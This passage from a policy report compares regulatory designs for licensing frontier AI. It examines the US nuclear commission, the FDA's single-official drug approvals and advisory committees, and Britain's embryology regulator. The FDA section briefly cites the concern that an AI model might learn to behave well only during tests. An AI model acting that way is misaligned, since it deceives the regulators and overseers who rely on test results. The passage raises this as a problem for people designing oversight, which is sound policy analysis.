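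Many of the most serious findings, however, had little to do with the number of commissioners. Applicants had to analyse only accidents in which one thing failed, and at Three Mile Island several things did. The staff strictly reviewed only parts labelled "safety-related". The valve that stuck open didn't have this label because there was a second valve behind it, and the second valve didn't have it because of the first. In 1976 the advisory committee had asked for more study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones. The staff classed this as a "generic issue", so the plant could get its operating licence two years later while it was still unresolved. A single administrator with the same staff and rules would presumably have granted the same licence.

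One episode in the inquiry's findings even supports having several commissioners. In 1978 an NRC inspector became worried about an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had shut off emergency cooling too soon. His superiors did nothing for about five months. He then went directly to two commissioners, who thought his complaint deserved a closer look. According to the Kemeny Commission, they met one week before operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake. A five-member commission gives a worried employee more people to approach, although in this case the meeting came too late to help.

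The inquiry also recommended that initial adjudicators decide licence applications and that an appeal board review their decisions, with no further appeal to the administrator. Supporters of a single licensing official for AI can cite the Kemeny report on management and emergencies, but the report would have given a board the final decision on contested licences.

The report also gave a reason to make the hard decision early. The NRC did its full safety review only when a plant applied to operate, by which time the company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars. The inquiry thought this could make officials reluctant to order big changes. A regulator that first looks at an AI model when its developer wants to release it could come under the same pressure, whether it is run by one official or a board of five.

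### Carter's compromise

Carter (1979), in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, said that he agreed fully with the inquiry's recommendations, but he kept the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He chose instead to strengthen the chairman, who until then had been the equal of the other four members in all decisions. He also replaced Joseph Hendrie as chairman, temporarily appointing another commissioner, John Ahearne.

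Carter set out the details in a reorganisation plan that he sent to Congress in March 1980. The commission would still make policy, write rules and decide cases by majority vote. It would also approve the budget, major reorganisations and some senior appointments. Everything else would go to the chairman, including control of the staff. Existing law had prevented the commission from delegating its emergency powers to one member. The plan authorised the chairman to act alone in an emergency, following procedures the commission had already approved, and required him to report to it afterwards. The heads of staff offices could still go straight to the commissioners if they believed that the agency was neglecting a critical safety issue.

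In the White House's *Message of the President* (1980), Carter argued that policy, rules and individual cases needed "collegial deliberation", but management needed one publicly accountable person. He cited an NRC-funded study that described five equal commissioners dealing separately with office directors who each ran an "independent fiefdom". In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Congress's auditor, GAO, similarly blamed the agency's slow and indecisive performance on a lack of leadership by the commissioners. In *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*, GAO called for a stronger chairman if the commission was kept.

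In a December 1979 letter, the NRC's staff noted that the industry might find a single administrator easier to deal with. But they added that if the administrator also had the final say on licences, the rules against private contact with the parties might isolate the administrator from the industry, much as they had isolated the commissioners. The isolation that the Kemeny inquiry disliked therefore came partly from the duty to judge cases fairly, which a single administrator deciding licences would also have.

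A writer in City Journal wants to replace the commission with one administrator who reports to the Secretary of Energy, so that somebody has both the power and the motive to approve new reactors. In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney also thinks the NRC obstructs nuclear power, but argues that reorganising the agency doesn't change the incentives of the people in it.

### The chairman and Yucca Mountain

The 1980 plan made a dispute over the chairman's powers likely, because a chairman who controls the staff can sometimes settle a case without a vote. Gregory Jaczko, whom President Obama made chairman in 2009, tested those powers over Yucca Mountain, the proposed burial site for nuclear waste in Nevada. The Obama administration wanted to abandon the site, and in 2010 the Department of Energy tried to withdraw its licence application. A three-member board ruled that it couldn't. That October, Jaczko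 told the staff to start closing down their safety review anyway, arguing that the proposed budget provided money only for closure.

Jaczko treated the instruction as budget management, which was the chairman's responsibility, but some of his colleagues thought ending a licence review was a policy decision for all five commissioners. Commissioner William Ostendorff proposed a vote to keep the review going, but most of the others didn't take part, so the instruction stood. The NRC's Inspector General later concluded that Jaczko had acted within his authority but had not been open with his colleagues about what he intended. The investigators also interviewed Carter about the 1980 plan. Carter thought the majority should prevail over the chairman, according to Atomic Insights' *President Carter's opinion of whether Jaczko exceeded authorities granted by Reorganization Act*.

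In the licensing case, the commissioners took over a year to rule on the board's decision, then split 2–2 in September 2011 with one member recused. The tie left the board's ruling in place, but the review stopped for lack of money. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume it.

In October 2011 the other four commissioners, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to the White House to complain about how Jaczko ran the agency. The Republican-led House Oversight Committee (2011) reported that he behaved like the single administrator whom Congress and the White House had rejected in 1980. Jaczko denied mistreating anyone and said he was pursuing safety. He announced his resignation in May 2012.

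The conflict took much of the commissioners' time and goodwill, and it didn't keep the Yucca review open. It did produce information, because four commissioners from both parties, with full access to the agency, could tell Congress how the chairman was using his powers. Nobody could dismiss them as partisan opponents or disgruntled staff. If a single administrator had quietly closed the review, outsiders would have had to rely on leaks and lawsuits to learn about it. The episode suggests that an AI statute with a strong chair should specify who can suspend an application by withdrawing its staff or money, since doing so amounts to refusing it.

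### The Vogtle vote

On 9 February 2012, in the middle of this dispute, the commission voted 4–1 to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first it had approved for construction since 1978. The licence covered both building and operating the reactors, so the commissioners would not get a second full review.

Jaczko voted no. Eleven months earlier, an earthquake and tsunami had caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and an NRC task force had since recommended new safety measures. Jaczko wanted a binding condition requiring Vogtle to make these improvements before it started operating. He said he couldn't support the licence as if Fukushima had never happened. The majority agreed that the lessons of Fukushima mattered, but argued that the NRC was already turning them into requirements for all reactors and could impose those on Vogtle after issuing the licence.

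The majority turned out to be largely right about the procedure. In March 2012 the NRC ordered reactor owners to prepare for the loss of all normal power and cooling after an extreme natural event, and the order covered the new units at Vogtle. When it licensed two reactors at the Summer plant in South Carolina later that month, again over Jaczko's dissent, it included a condition on such events in the licence. His dissent may have encouraged these steps, but work on the orders had begun long before, so the dissent probably deserves little credit.

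Even so, the published dissent showed that the commissioners disagreed about whether a promise to regulate later was good enough. Congress, the courts and the company's neighbours could read both answers.

The vote is also a rare case in which the choice between one decider and several clearly mattered. The president had picked Jaczko to lead the agency, and Jaczko would have withheld the licence until it contained his condition, but his four colleagues outvoted him. Whether this counts for or against the commission depends on whether the condition was needed after Fukushima. Vogtle's record since then can't settle that, because the plant hasn't faced a comparable disaster.

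### Deliberating under the Sunshine Act

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 restricts how commissioners may talk to each other. It applies to federal agencies headed by several presidential appointees, not to those headed by a single administrator. When enough members to act for the agency deliberate on its business, that counts as a meeting, which they must normally announce a week ahead and open to the public. The NRC needs three members to act, so two commissioners can discuss a reactor privately, but three normally can't.

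The Act has exceptions, including one for formal licensing cases. Since 1999 the NRC has interpreted "meeting" narrowly enough to allow informal background discussions. Members must still vote to close a meeting or hold one at short notice. One NRC transcript from Ahearne's time as chairman opens with such a vote, which the commissioners needed before they could discuss how to receive and release a special report on Three Mile Island.

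The commissioners do much of their work on paper. The staff or lawyers circulate a document, each commissioner sends in a written vote, and assistants carry proposals between offices. A public session then confirms the result. The NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2026) records one such session, in which the Kemmerer permit was the last of six items. The commissioners said "aye" 29 times in all, and nobody said no. When the chairman, Ho Nieh, invited comments on the decisions, his colleagues shook their heads to decline.

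So a law meant to open up deliberation can leave the public watching a formality. It is less clear whether the decisions suffer. In the Bank of England's experiment, committees that couldn't talk did as well as those that could. Writing votes separately may also help members form their own opinions, provided they don't wait to see how the others have voted. But it is a clumsy way to negotiate a licence condition, and it gives assistants more influence. A single head can argue the matter out in private with every adviser at once.

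In a three-member AI commission with a quorum of two, any conversation between two members about a pending rule could count as a meeting. Members of a five-member commission with a quorum of three can at least discuss the rule in pairs without holding a meeting.

### The commission since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set fixed deadlines of 18 months for deciding an application to build or operate a new reactor and 12 months for one to keep an existing reactor running. The order also required the agency to cut the staff and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum and focus the committee's reviews on novel issues.

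Three weeks later the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) reports that no president had dismissed a sitting commissioner before. The Supreme Court has since affirmed the power to do so in Trump v. Slaughter. Another commissioner resigned at the end of July, leaving the NRC with three members, just enough for a quorum. The agency also lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff during the year, including many of its most senior technical experts.

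By late December the commission had five members again. Three of them have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of past commissioners. Nieh, who became chairman in January 2026, has promised that the NRC "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment", though he says this involves no compromise on safety. Having worked in the industry doesn't mean a commissioner is captured by it, and Nieh also spent more than 20 years at the NRC. But one president was able to change the agency's direction within a year, despite the staggered terms and the party limit.

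The NRC then issued three construction permits in 2026. Kemmerer's came in March. The Clinch River project in Tennessee, which the NRC had expected to finish reviewing by December, got its permit after 14 months (NRC, 2026). Long Mott's followed in November, on an 18-month schedule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). The agency has also sped up licence renewals. In a speech, the NRC (2026) cited two that took less than 12 months, where similar ones had recently taken more than 18.

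The unanimous Kemmerer vote is difficult to interpret. The commissioners may have had no reason to dissent, since the staff and the advisory committee had both supported the permit. However, Jaczko voted against the Vogtle project even though his own president had supported it with a loan guarantee, and a commissioner who wanted to do the same now would have to consider the risk of dismissal. If commissioners stop dissenting in such cases, a five-member vote will give the public little more than one person's signature would.

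### Where the delay came from

The commissioners' stage took up about a seventh of the 22 months the NRC spent on the Kemmerer construction permit, although critics often blame the NRC's structure for slow licensing. The NRC accepted the application on 14 May 2024, and the staff finished their safety evaluation on 1 December 2025, about eight months earlier than planned. The commissioners' review, hearing and vote took another three months, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor* (2026).

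The final stage of the Vogtle review took up a similar share of the time. The NRC accepted that application in mid-2008, the staff finished their evaluation in August 2011, and the commissioners voted six months later. The agency spent some of those six months approving changes to the reactor's standard design, which it would have had to do whether a board or one official led it.

The speed of reviews has changed a lot while the number of commissioners has stayed at five. The staff attributed their faster review of Kemmerer to a small core team, more use of audits, shorter documents and a legal review that concentrated on unusual requests. None of these changes required a single official in charge. Political pressure and the choice of chairman also seem to affect speed. In 1981 President Reagan reappointed Hendrie as chairman in place of Ahearne, which people saw as a response to slow licensing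 after Three Mile Island. It is too early to know whether the faster reviews of 2025 and 2026 are as careful as the old ones, because TerraPower doesn't expect to finish building Kemmerer until 2031.

The mandatory hearing caused some of the remaining delay. The commission's rules used to tie it to the findings needed for a permit, so it came near the end of the review. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) separated the two, so the hearing can now take place earlier without holding up the decision. At Clinch River, the NRC held a new kind of hearing in August 2026, with a staff presentation and up to three hours for public comment. A single administrator under the same statute would also have had to hold hearings.

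Still, some of the delay comes from deciding as a group. The commissioners had over a year to rule on Yucca Mountain and ended in a tie. At the session that approved Kemmerer, they also settled an appeal by the Sierra Club and Beyond Nuclear over a plant in Virginia. The commission paper on that appeal has a 2024 number, so the appeal had been waiting for at least 14 months. The shortage of members in 2025 may partly explain the wait. After a workshop with former commissioners and staff, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) called for realistic deadlines for commissioners' votes. It seems that commissioners can decide quickly when they have a deadline, but leave cases waiting when they don't.

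The commissioners also approve the safety rules that the staff apply, so some of the staff's slowness could be their responsibility. GAO blamed them in 1980, finding that they left the staff without direction. But the present commission, which has the same number of members and the same voting rule, finished new licensing rules for advanced reactors 21 months before its legal deadline. A lack of direction therefore looks more like a failing of particular commissioners than an unavoidable result of having five of them.

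At Kemmerer, 37 days passed between the staff's last written answers and the vote. A single administrator might have decided sooner. The delay hardly matters for a reactor that takes five years to build, but an AI regulator might have to finish its whole review within two or three months. A five-week wait for votes would take up much of that time. A commission working that quickly would need a short voting deadline in its statute, and a rule for what happens to the application if the members miss it.

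## The Food and Drug Administration: one responsible official with expert advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Congress gave this power to one cabinet member, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, so approval doesn't require a vote, whereas a reactor permit needs a majority of the nuclear commissioners. In practice, an official several levels below the secretary signs most approvals after reading the staff's assessments and sometimes hearing from outside experts. Some AI bills in Congress would also give one person the final say, so it helps to know how often FDA officials reject advice and how those decisions turned out.

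### How the power reaches the person who signs

Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* (2011), nobody may sell a new drug across state lines unless the secretary of health and human services has approved an application for it. The secretary has delegated nearly all of this power to the FDA's commissioner, who may delegate it further, according to the FDA's *Delegations of Authority to the Commissioner of Food and Drugs* (2023). The secretary, who is above the FDA, still approves some regulations, including those that raise highly significant public issues about drugs.

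The commissioner has delegated the decisions further down the agency. The FDA's *New Drug Applications, Abbreviated New Drug Applications, and their Supplements* (2026) authorises listed officials to perform all of the commissioner's functions in approving drugs within their jurisdiction. The agency has one centre for drugs and another for biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies, each with its own offices and divisions. An office director usually signs the approval of an entirely new drug, and a division director can sign for many smaller changes. An archived FDA *Manual of Standard Operating Procedures and Policies* divided gene-therapy approvals in much the same way.

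However, the FDA's *General Redelegations of Authority from the Commissioner to Other Officers* (2025) still allows the commissioner to exercise every delegated power on the list. In the hierarchies that Sah and Stiglitz modelled, any level could stop a project. An FDA superior can reverse a refusal from below, so the lower levels give less protection against a wrongful grant.

Doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists on the review team each write an assessment. *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* (eCFR) allows 180 days for a review, which ends in approval or a "complete response letter", a refusal that lists the application's problems. Under targets negotiated with the industry, reviews typically take six to ten months.

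An earlier stage of drug regulation is closer to a training licence, because the FDA is judging a plan, as an AI regulator would. Before testing a new drug on people, a company must send the agency its plan, and it may start after 30 days unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". A division director can order a hold by telephone and explain it in writing later. Unlike the drug company, an AI developer would have to wait for the regulator's answer before starting.

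Congress made a separate rule for emergencies. Under the text in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the secretary may immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an imminent hazard. This is the fastest type of order, and the secretary, who is the most senior official, can't delegate the power to issue it.

### Advisory committees and their votes

For a difficult application, the FDA can call an advisory committee, whose outside experts question the company and FDA staff in public and then usually vote. The commissioner decides whether to call one, under the federal rules on eCFR, and has "sole discretion" over what to do with the advice, according to FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*. FDA officials can also select temporary voting members and sign conflict-of-interest waivers, according to the agency's index of delegations, so the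 agency has some control over who advises it.

FDA officials usually follow their advisory committees' votes. Daval and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2023) studied 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's action matched the committee's vote 88% of the time. The agency approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and about a third of those they opposed. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (*Milbank Quarterly*, 2019) studied 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015, including some on medical devices, and found that the agency disagreed with the committee in 22% of cases. The agency was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of these disagreements.

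These results seem to conflict, probably partly because Daval and colleagues counted later approvals, and a company can return with better data after a refusal. Neither study shows whether the agency or its advisers were right when they disagreed. Committee members also read the staff's briefing documents, so some of the agreement comes from shared evidence.

BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies found the FDA went against its advisers in three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. The agency approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. Seven votes is a very small sample, and if the old rate still applied, three or more such decisions would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

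Many of the experts who understand a drug have worked for the company that makes it. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 members of drug committees from 1997 to 2011. Members with no financial ties voted for the company's product about 52% of the time, compared with 63% for those whose only ties were to that company. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone voted for its product 84% of the time. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

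This suggests that an AI regulator should worry more about an adviser who works with one developer than about one who works with five. It doesn't prove that money changed anybody's vote, since a company may hire people who already like its product.

An earlier study by Lurie and colleagues (2006) in *JAMA* covered 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one participant disclosed a conflict of interest at 73% of them, but only about 1% of participants stepped aside. Excluding participants with conflicts would have made the margins less favourable to the drugs in most of the votes studied, but would not have changed any majority. A larger committee can outvote a few members with conflicts, a safeguard that is missing when one official decides alone.

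An FDA official complained that too many advisory committee members don't do their homework, according to *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled* (Sutter, 2026). That is perhaps predictable, since a member who casts one of a dozen advisory votes has little reason to study the file closely.

### Three approvals over objections

Eteplirsen is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Patients produce almost none of a protein called dystrophin. The drug's maker, Sarepta, relied on a trial of 12 boys that had a placebo group for only the first 24 weeks. In April 2016 an FDA advisory committee voted 7–6 that Sarepta had not shown that the drug raised dystrophin to a level reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It also voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the drug had not been shown to work. The FDA then asked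 for early results from a later study, in which 48 weeks of treatment raised the average dystrophin level in 12 patients from 0.16% to 0.44% of normal.

The review team still opposed approval, but Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, overruled them. She judged that the small rise in dystrophin was reasonably likely to help patients. That was enough for accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug while it gathers more evidence. Ellis Unger, the office director who would normally have signed, appealed and called the drug "a scientifically elegant placebo". According to the internal board that heard the dispute, Woodcock had also argued that Sarepta needed capital to continue its research. The commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to her, and the agency approved eteplirsen that September. European regulators refused it in 2018, and Sarepta missed the original 2021 deadline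 for a trial to confirm the benefit.

In 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, because they looked likely to fail. It later analysed more complete data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit. The FDA's clinical reviewers found the successful trial persuasive, but its statistical reviewer did not. In November 2020 the advisory committee considered whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

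Seven months later the FDA approved aducanumab for a different reason, which was that it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. Officials had told the committee that they weren't relying on amyloid, so its members never voted on whether removing it justified approval. Billy Dunn, the head of the neuroscience office, supported the approval, and Patrizia Cavazzoni, the drug centre's director, agreed.

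Three committee members resigned. Woodcock, by then acting commissioner, asked for an independent investigation of the staff's contacts with Biogen. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, mostly limited coverage to patients in trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. But Dunn and Cavazzoni may have been partly right about the science. In 2023 the FDA gave full approval to lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, after a trial found that it modestly slowed decline.

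With Elevidys, a Sarepta gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the deciding official disagreed mainly with his staff. A trial of 41 boys had failed to show that it improved their movement more than a placebo did. Staff reviewers opposed approval, but an advisory committee voted 8–6 for it in May 2023. Peter Marks, the director of the biologics centre, overruled the reviewers and granted accelerated approval for children aged four and five who could walk.

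That autumn a trial of 125 boys missed its main goal. The treated boys' scores on a 34-point movement scale improved by 0.65 points more than the placebo group's, a difference that could easily have been chance. Marks gave more weight to secondary measures, such as how quickly the boys could stand up. In June 2024 he overruled the staff again and, without calling another committee, extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

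In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Marks had extended its approval to such patients in 2024. The FDA later added its strongest warning and removed approval for patients who can't walk. Of the three cases, this looks most like a wrongful grant, though the treatment's benefit for younger boys remains disputed.

The commissioner made none of these decisions, so a statute that names one official doesn't tell applicants which official will decide. The cases are also a skewed sample, because they became famous as controversial approvals. Still, each official had to give a written reason, and the FDA published the staff's objections, so an outsider can compare Woodcock's reasoning with Unger's.

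### The voucher council

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the commissioner, announced a programme that moved some decisions to more senior officials. Companies whose drugs served national priorities, including lower prices and domestic manufacturing, could get a voucher for a review lasting one to two months. Makary set up a council of senior officials to consider the applications.

Under the FDA's *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), the commissioner chairs the council but doesn't vote on whether a drug merits approval. The voters include the principal deputy commissioner, the centre directors, senior advisers and some subject experts. They hear from the review team and decide by simple majority of those present. The result goes to the relevant centre director, who makes a separate recommendation. The director must explain that recommendation in writing, whether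 or not the council agrees with it.

On paper, the centres still make the decision. The FDA's *The Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), a set of slides for staff, describes both recommendations as non-binding. The office or division director should sign the approval, although more senior managers may override that director. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* web page also leaves approval with the product centre.

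Unnamed people familiar with the process gave the Associated Press a different account. They said senior leaders approved drugs by a committee vote in which staff reviewers had no say, as reported in The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*. The written procedures were only weeks old at the time, so they may have changed the practice, or the practice may never have matched them.

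According to the same report, George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, declined to sign approvals under the programme because he doubted its legality. Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, also declined after looking into the legal implications. The job then went to the deputy chief medical officer. Having to sign personally gave two senior officials a reason to hesitate, as supporters of personal signatures would hope, but the agency could keep looking until it found someone willing.

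Approvals have been fast, but how fast depends on the date from which they are counted. The consumer group CSPI (2026), which opposes the programme, counted an average of 102 days from the announcement of a voucher to approval for the first seven drugs. One of them got its voucher three days before approval, and the average without that drug is 119 days. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reported that the first four approvals all came within the promised two months, presumably counting from the application. The agency also refused a drug that had a voucher, so the council did not approve drugs automatically.

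Some of the time savings came from skipping steps. Eli Lilly wanted the FDA to check its obesity-drug application for completeness in one week instead of the usual 60 days, and they settled on two weeks. When reviewers pointed out gaps in the data, a senior official reportedly told them, "If the science is sound then you can overlook the regulations."

Most of the council's voters worked for the commissioner who chaired it, so their votes were hardly independent. CSPI also found that companies with White House pricing deals made 10 of the 22 drugs that received vouchers. Officials told the news outlet STAT that Makary had cleared the selections with the White House, and that the White House had apparently vetoed at least one, according to Mondaq's *Will The CNPV Program See Its First Birthday?*. Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the drug centre in late 2025, thinks the programme breached the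 separation between political appointees and drug reviews, as Sutter (2026) reports in *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*.

Makary resigned in May 2026. By November the council had "gone dormant" and no new vouchers had appeared since he left, according to a Reuters report summarised in BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The FDA said work on the pilot was continuing. Twelve of the 22 drugs now have approval, and the council did not vet the two most recent. So career staff can apparently work this fast without a panel of senior officials above them, at least for a few favoured drugs.

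### Fewer meetings, fewer published refusals

Advisory committees nearly disappeared over the same period. In September 2025 Tidmarsh said he would like to stop holding them on individual drugs, which he considered redundant and a lot of work. He argued, in CBS News' *Under Trump, FDA seeks to abandon expert reviews of new drugs*, that the FDA had begun publishing its refusal letters, which gave the public a similar view of its reasoning. Califf disagreed, saying that officials find it useful to hear from other experts before they decide, though he had once suggested that committees might discuss drugs without voting.

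A published letter can't fully replace a meeting, because it arrives after the decision. The FDA also appears to have paused publishing the letters, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). No law guarantees the public a meeting on each contested drug or a copy of each refusal, so new leadership can end both.

The FDA's drug advisory committees resumed meeting on 30 April 2026 after a nine-month gap. Cancer specialists voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca drug and 7–1 for another, as McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. A former FDA official who attended thought the members had fixated on whether the first drug helped patients live longer, which its trial wasn't large enough to measure.

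In July another panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, a cause favoured by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Committees can be too permissive as well as too strict, and the quality of their advice depends on who is chosen to serve on them.

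### Where drug approval fits frontier AI

People who propose "an FDA for AI" usually mean the agency's power to block a product until the company has tested it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation. The testing and the veto reinforce each other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator sets a higher bar for release than they do, and the regulator can influence how they test because it needs the results. New drugs also earn more than old ones, so even a rich company wants to stay on good terms with the people who will judge its next product. That incentive might be even stronger for AI developers, whose models go out of date within a year or so.

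In other respects, AI models are less like drugs. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from thousands of patients all concern the same thing. A developer or customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new software after the tests, and it may then behave differently. Drug reviewers also know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can often estimate how common they are. AI testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but mostly try things that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also cite the worry that a model might learn to behave well only during tests.

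Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals and outside scientists, but an AI company can run tests privately and decide what to record. Even drug companies don't always finish tests they owe the regulator. Within five years, they had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008. An AI licence that relied on promises of later testing could have the same problem.

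AI fits the FDA model better in other ways. Few companies can afford frontier training, and the owners of large data centres can see an enormous computing job even if its developer doesn't report it. But developers could move training to a country with weaker rules, and dangerous software crosses borders more easily than drugs do.

Carpenter and Ezell also ask whether approval should start before release. A failed drug poses little danger on a shelf, but thieves can copy an unreleased model and use it. They suggest that a large training run, some later modifications or the operation of a big data centre might need permission, but don't settle the matter. They think the main obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

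Neither obstacle has to be permanent. The FDA began in 1906 with powers over products already on sale, gained the power to review drugs before sale in the 1930s, and could not demand proof of effectiveness until 1962. However, the worst AI accident might happen before a regulator has had decades to learn. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites their work and is more favourable to approval regulation for frontier AI, though it also recommends that governments take several preparatory steps first.

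Their paper is more about the veto than about how many people hold it, but the weak evidence is relevant to both. When Woodcock approved eteplirsen, anybody could see that she was relying on a rise from 0.16% to 0.44%. An official who licenses a training run would have no comparable figure, so critics would find it harder to show that the official had ignored the evidence. This is a reason to want more independent opinions on a training run than on a drug.

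### Reputation as a restraint

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argued that much of the FDA's power comes from its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies and politicians. Officials who want to keep that power have reason to avoid decisions that make the agency look careless or weak. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, refused to accept the evidence for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The company seeking approval complained to her superiors, but she kept asking for more data until doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. The episode made her famous and helped the FDA win stronger powers in 1962.

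Concern for its reputation can make a regulator too cautious, because people harmed by a drug are often easier to identify than people harmed by a delay in approving one. Patients can counter this pressure by organising, as families affected by Duchenne muscular dystrophy did when they campaigned for eteplirsen. If a regulator refused to license a training run, a rich company would complain, but nobody could identify the patients whom the model might have helped.

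A new AI agency would have no reputation to protect at first, so it would need other restraints until it built one. Even an established reputation does little to restrain an official who expects to leave soon. Michael Davis took over the drug centre in May 2026 as at least its fifth head since the start of 2025, judging by the predecessors listed in BioSpace's *Makary’s reforms will live on at FDA even as leadership turns over*. The career staff will live with the agency's reputation much longer than most of the people who can overrule them.

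### Pressure on one desk

In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, then head of the biologics centre, refused to let the agency review Moderna's new flu vaccine. He reportedly overruled the director of the vaccines office and other staff. The agency reversed the decision eight days later, after Moderna had amended its application and Makary had spoken with President Trump, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Circle of Trust Is Shrinking, Making Many Decisions Feel Like ‘Fiat’*.

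Supporters of a single official could reasonably argue that if the refusal was a mistake, the FDA corrected it in eight days, faster than most commissions could have arranged a rehearing. But a company without access to the president might have waited much longer, and the same phone call could have led the FDA to reverse a sound refusal.

Prasad's judgement was sometimes at least as good as that of the people around him. In July 2025 he reportedly pushed aside two senior officials over the rejection of Capricor's Duchenne treatment. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust* reports that an advisory committee voted 9–3 against the treatment a year later, when results from a larger trial were available. The next day the committee voted 10–3 for a melanoma treatment from Replimune that the FDA had refused twice. FDA staff considered the main trial of Replimune's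 treatment uninterpretable, and the agency missed its August deadline for a decision.

After Makary and Prasad left, their temporary successors reversed several of their positions on treatments for rare diseases. Some of these reversals may have been improvements, but they also show that a refused company can wait for a new official and try again. A commission with staggered terms changes its positions more slowly, whether the change is good or bad. A statute that gives the decision to one official could provide some of the same stability by requiring new evidence before a refused company reapplies.

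Knowing whom to blame hasn't affected careers much either. Woodcock later became the agency's acting commissioner. Marks lost his job in 2025, but after a dispute with Kennedy about vaccines, not because of Elevidys. The published reviews have done more to hold officials accountable, because they let outsiders see exactly what each official rejected. An AI law could require published reviews for every licence, with written reasons whenever the deciding official overrules the staff. It could also make an outside committee compulsory for the largest runs.

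One advantage of a single head is that the agency never loses its quorum. When Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, resigned, the government named Brenner to replace him on 1 December 2026 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Drug approvals don't have to stop while the Senate argues about a permanent commissioner. But this also gives the government less reason to hurry to appoint one. Some analysts now expect the FDA to go without a full-time commissioner for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

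## Britain's embryology regulator: licence committees with lay members

In Britain, clinics need a licence to create human embryos outside the body, and laboratories need one to do research on them. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) issues these licences, mostly through small committees. Lay people vote alongside specialists on some of the HFEA's hardest decisions, unlike at the FDA, where outside experts advise and officials decide.

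The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory, was born in England in 1978. Many people were uneasy about what scientists might do with embryos, and the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the ethics and the law. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing body with a lay chair and substantial lay membership. Parliament passed an Act in 1990 to create the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began work the next year as the first regulator of its kind, according to the HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026).

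### Who sits and who votes

The health secretary appoints every member of the Authority, for up to three years at a time. Under the Act's *Schedule 1 The Authority*, the chair and deputy chair must never have been doctors, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or directly commissioned or funded research on them. People with any of these backgrounds must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. Eight lay members and five professionals were present at a meeting in January 2021 (HFEA (2021)).

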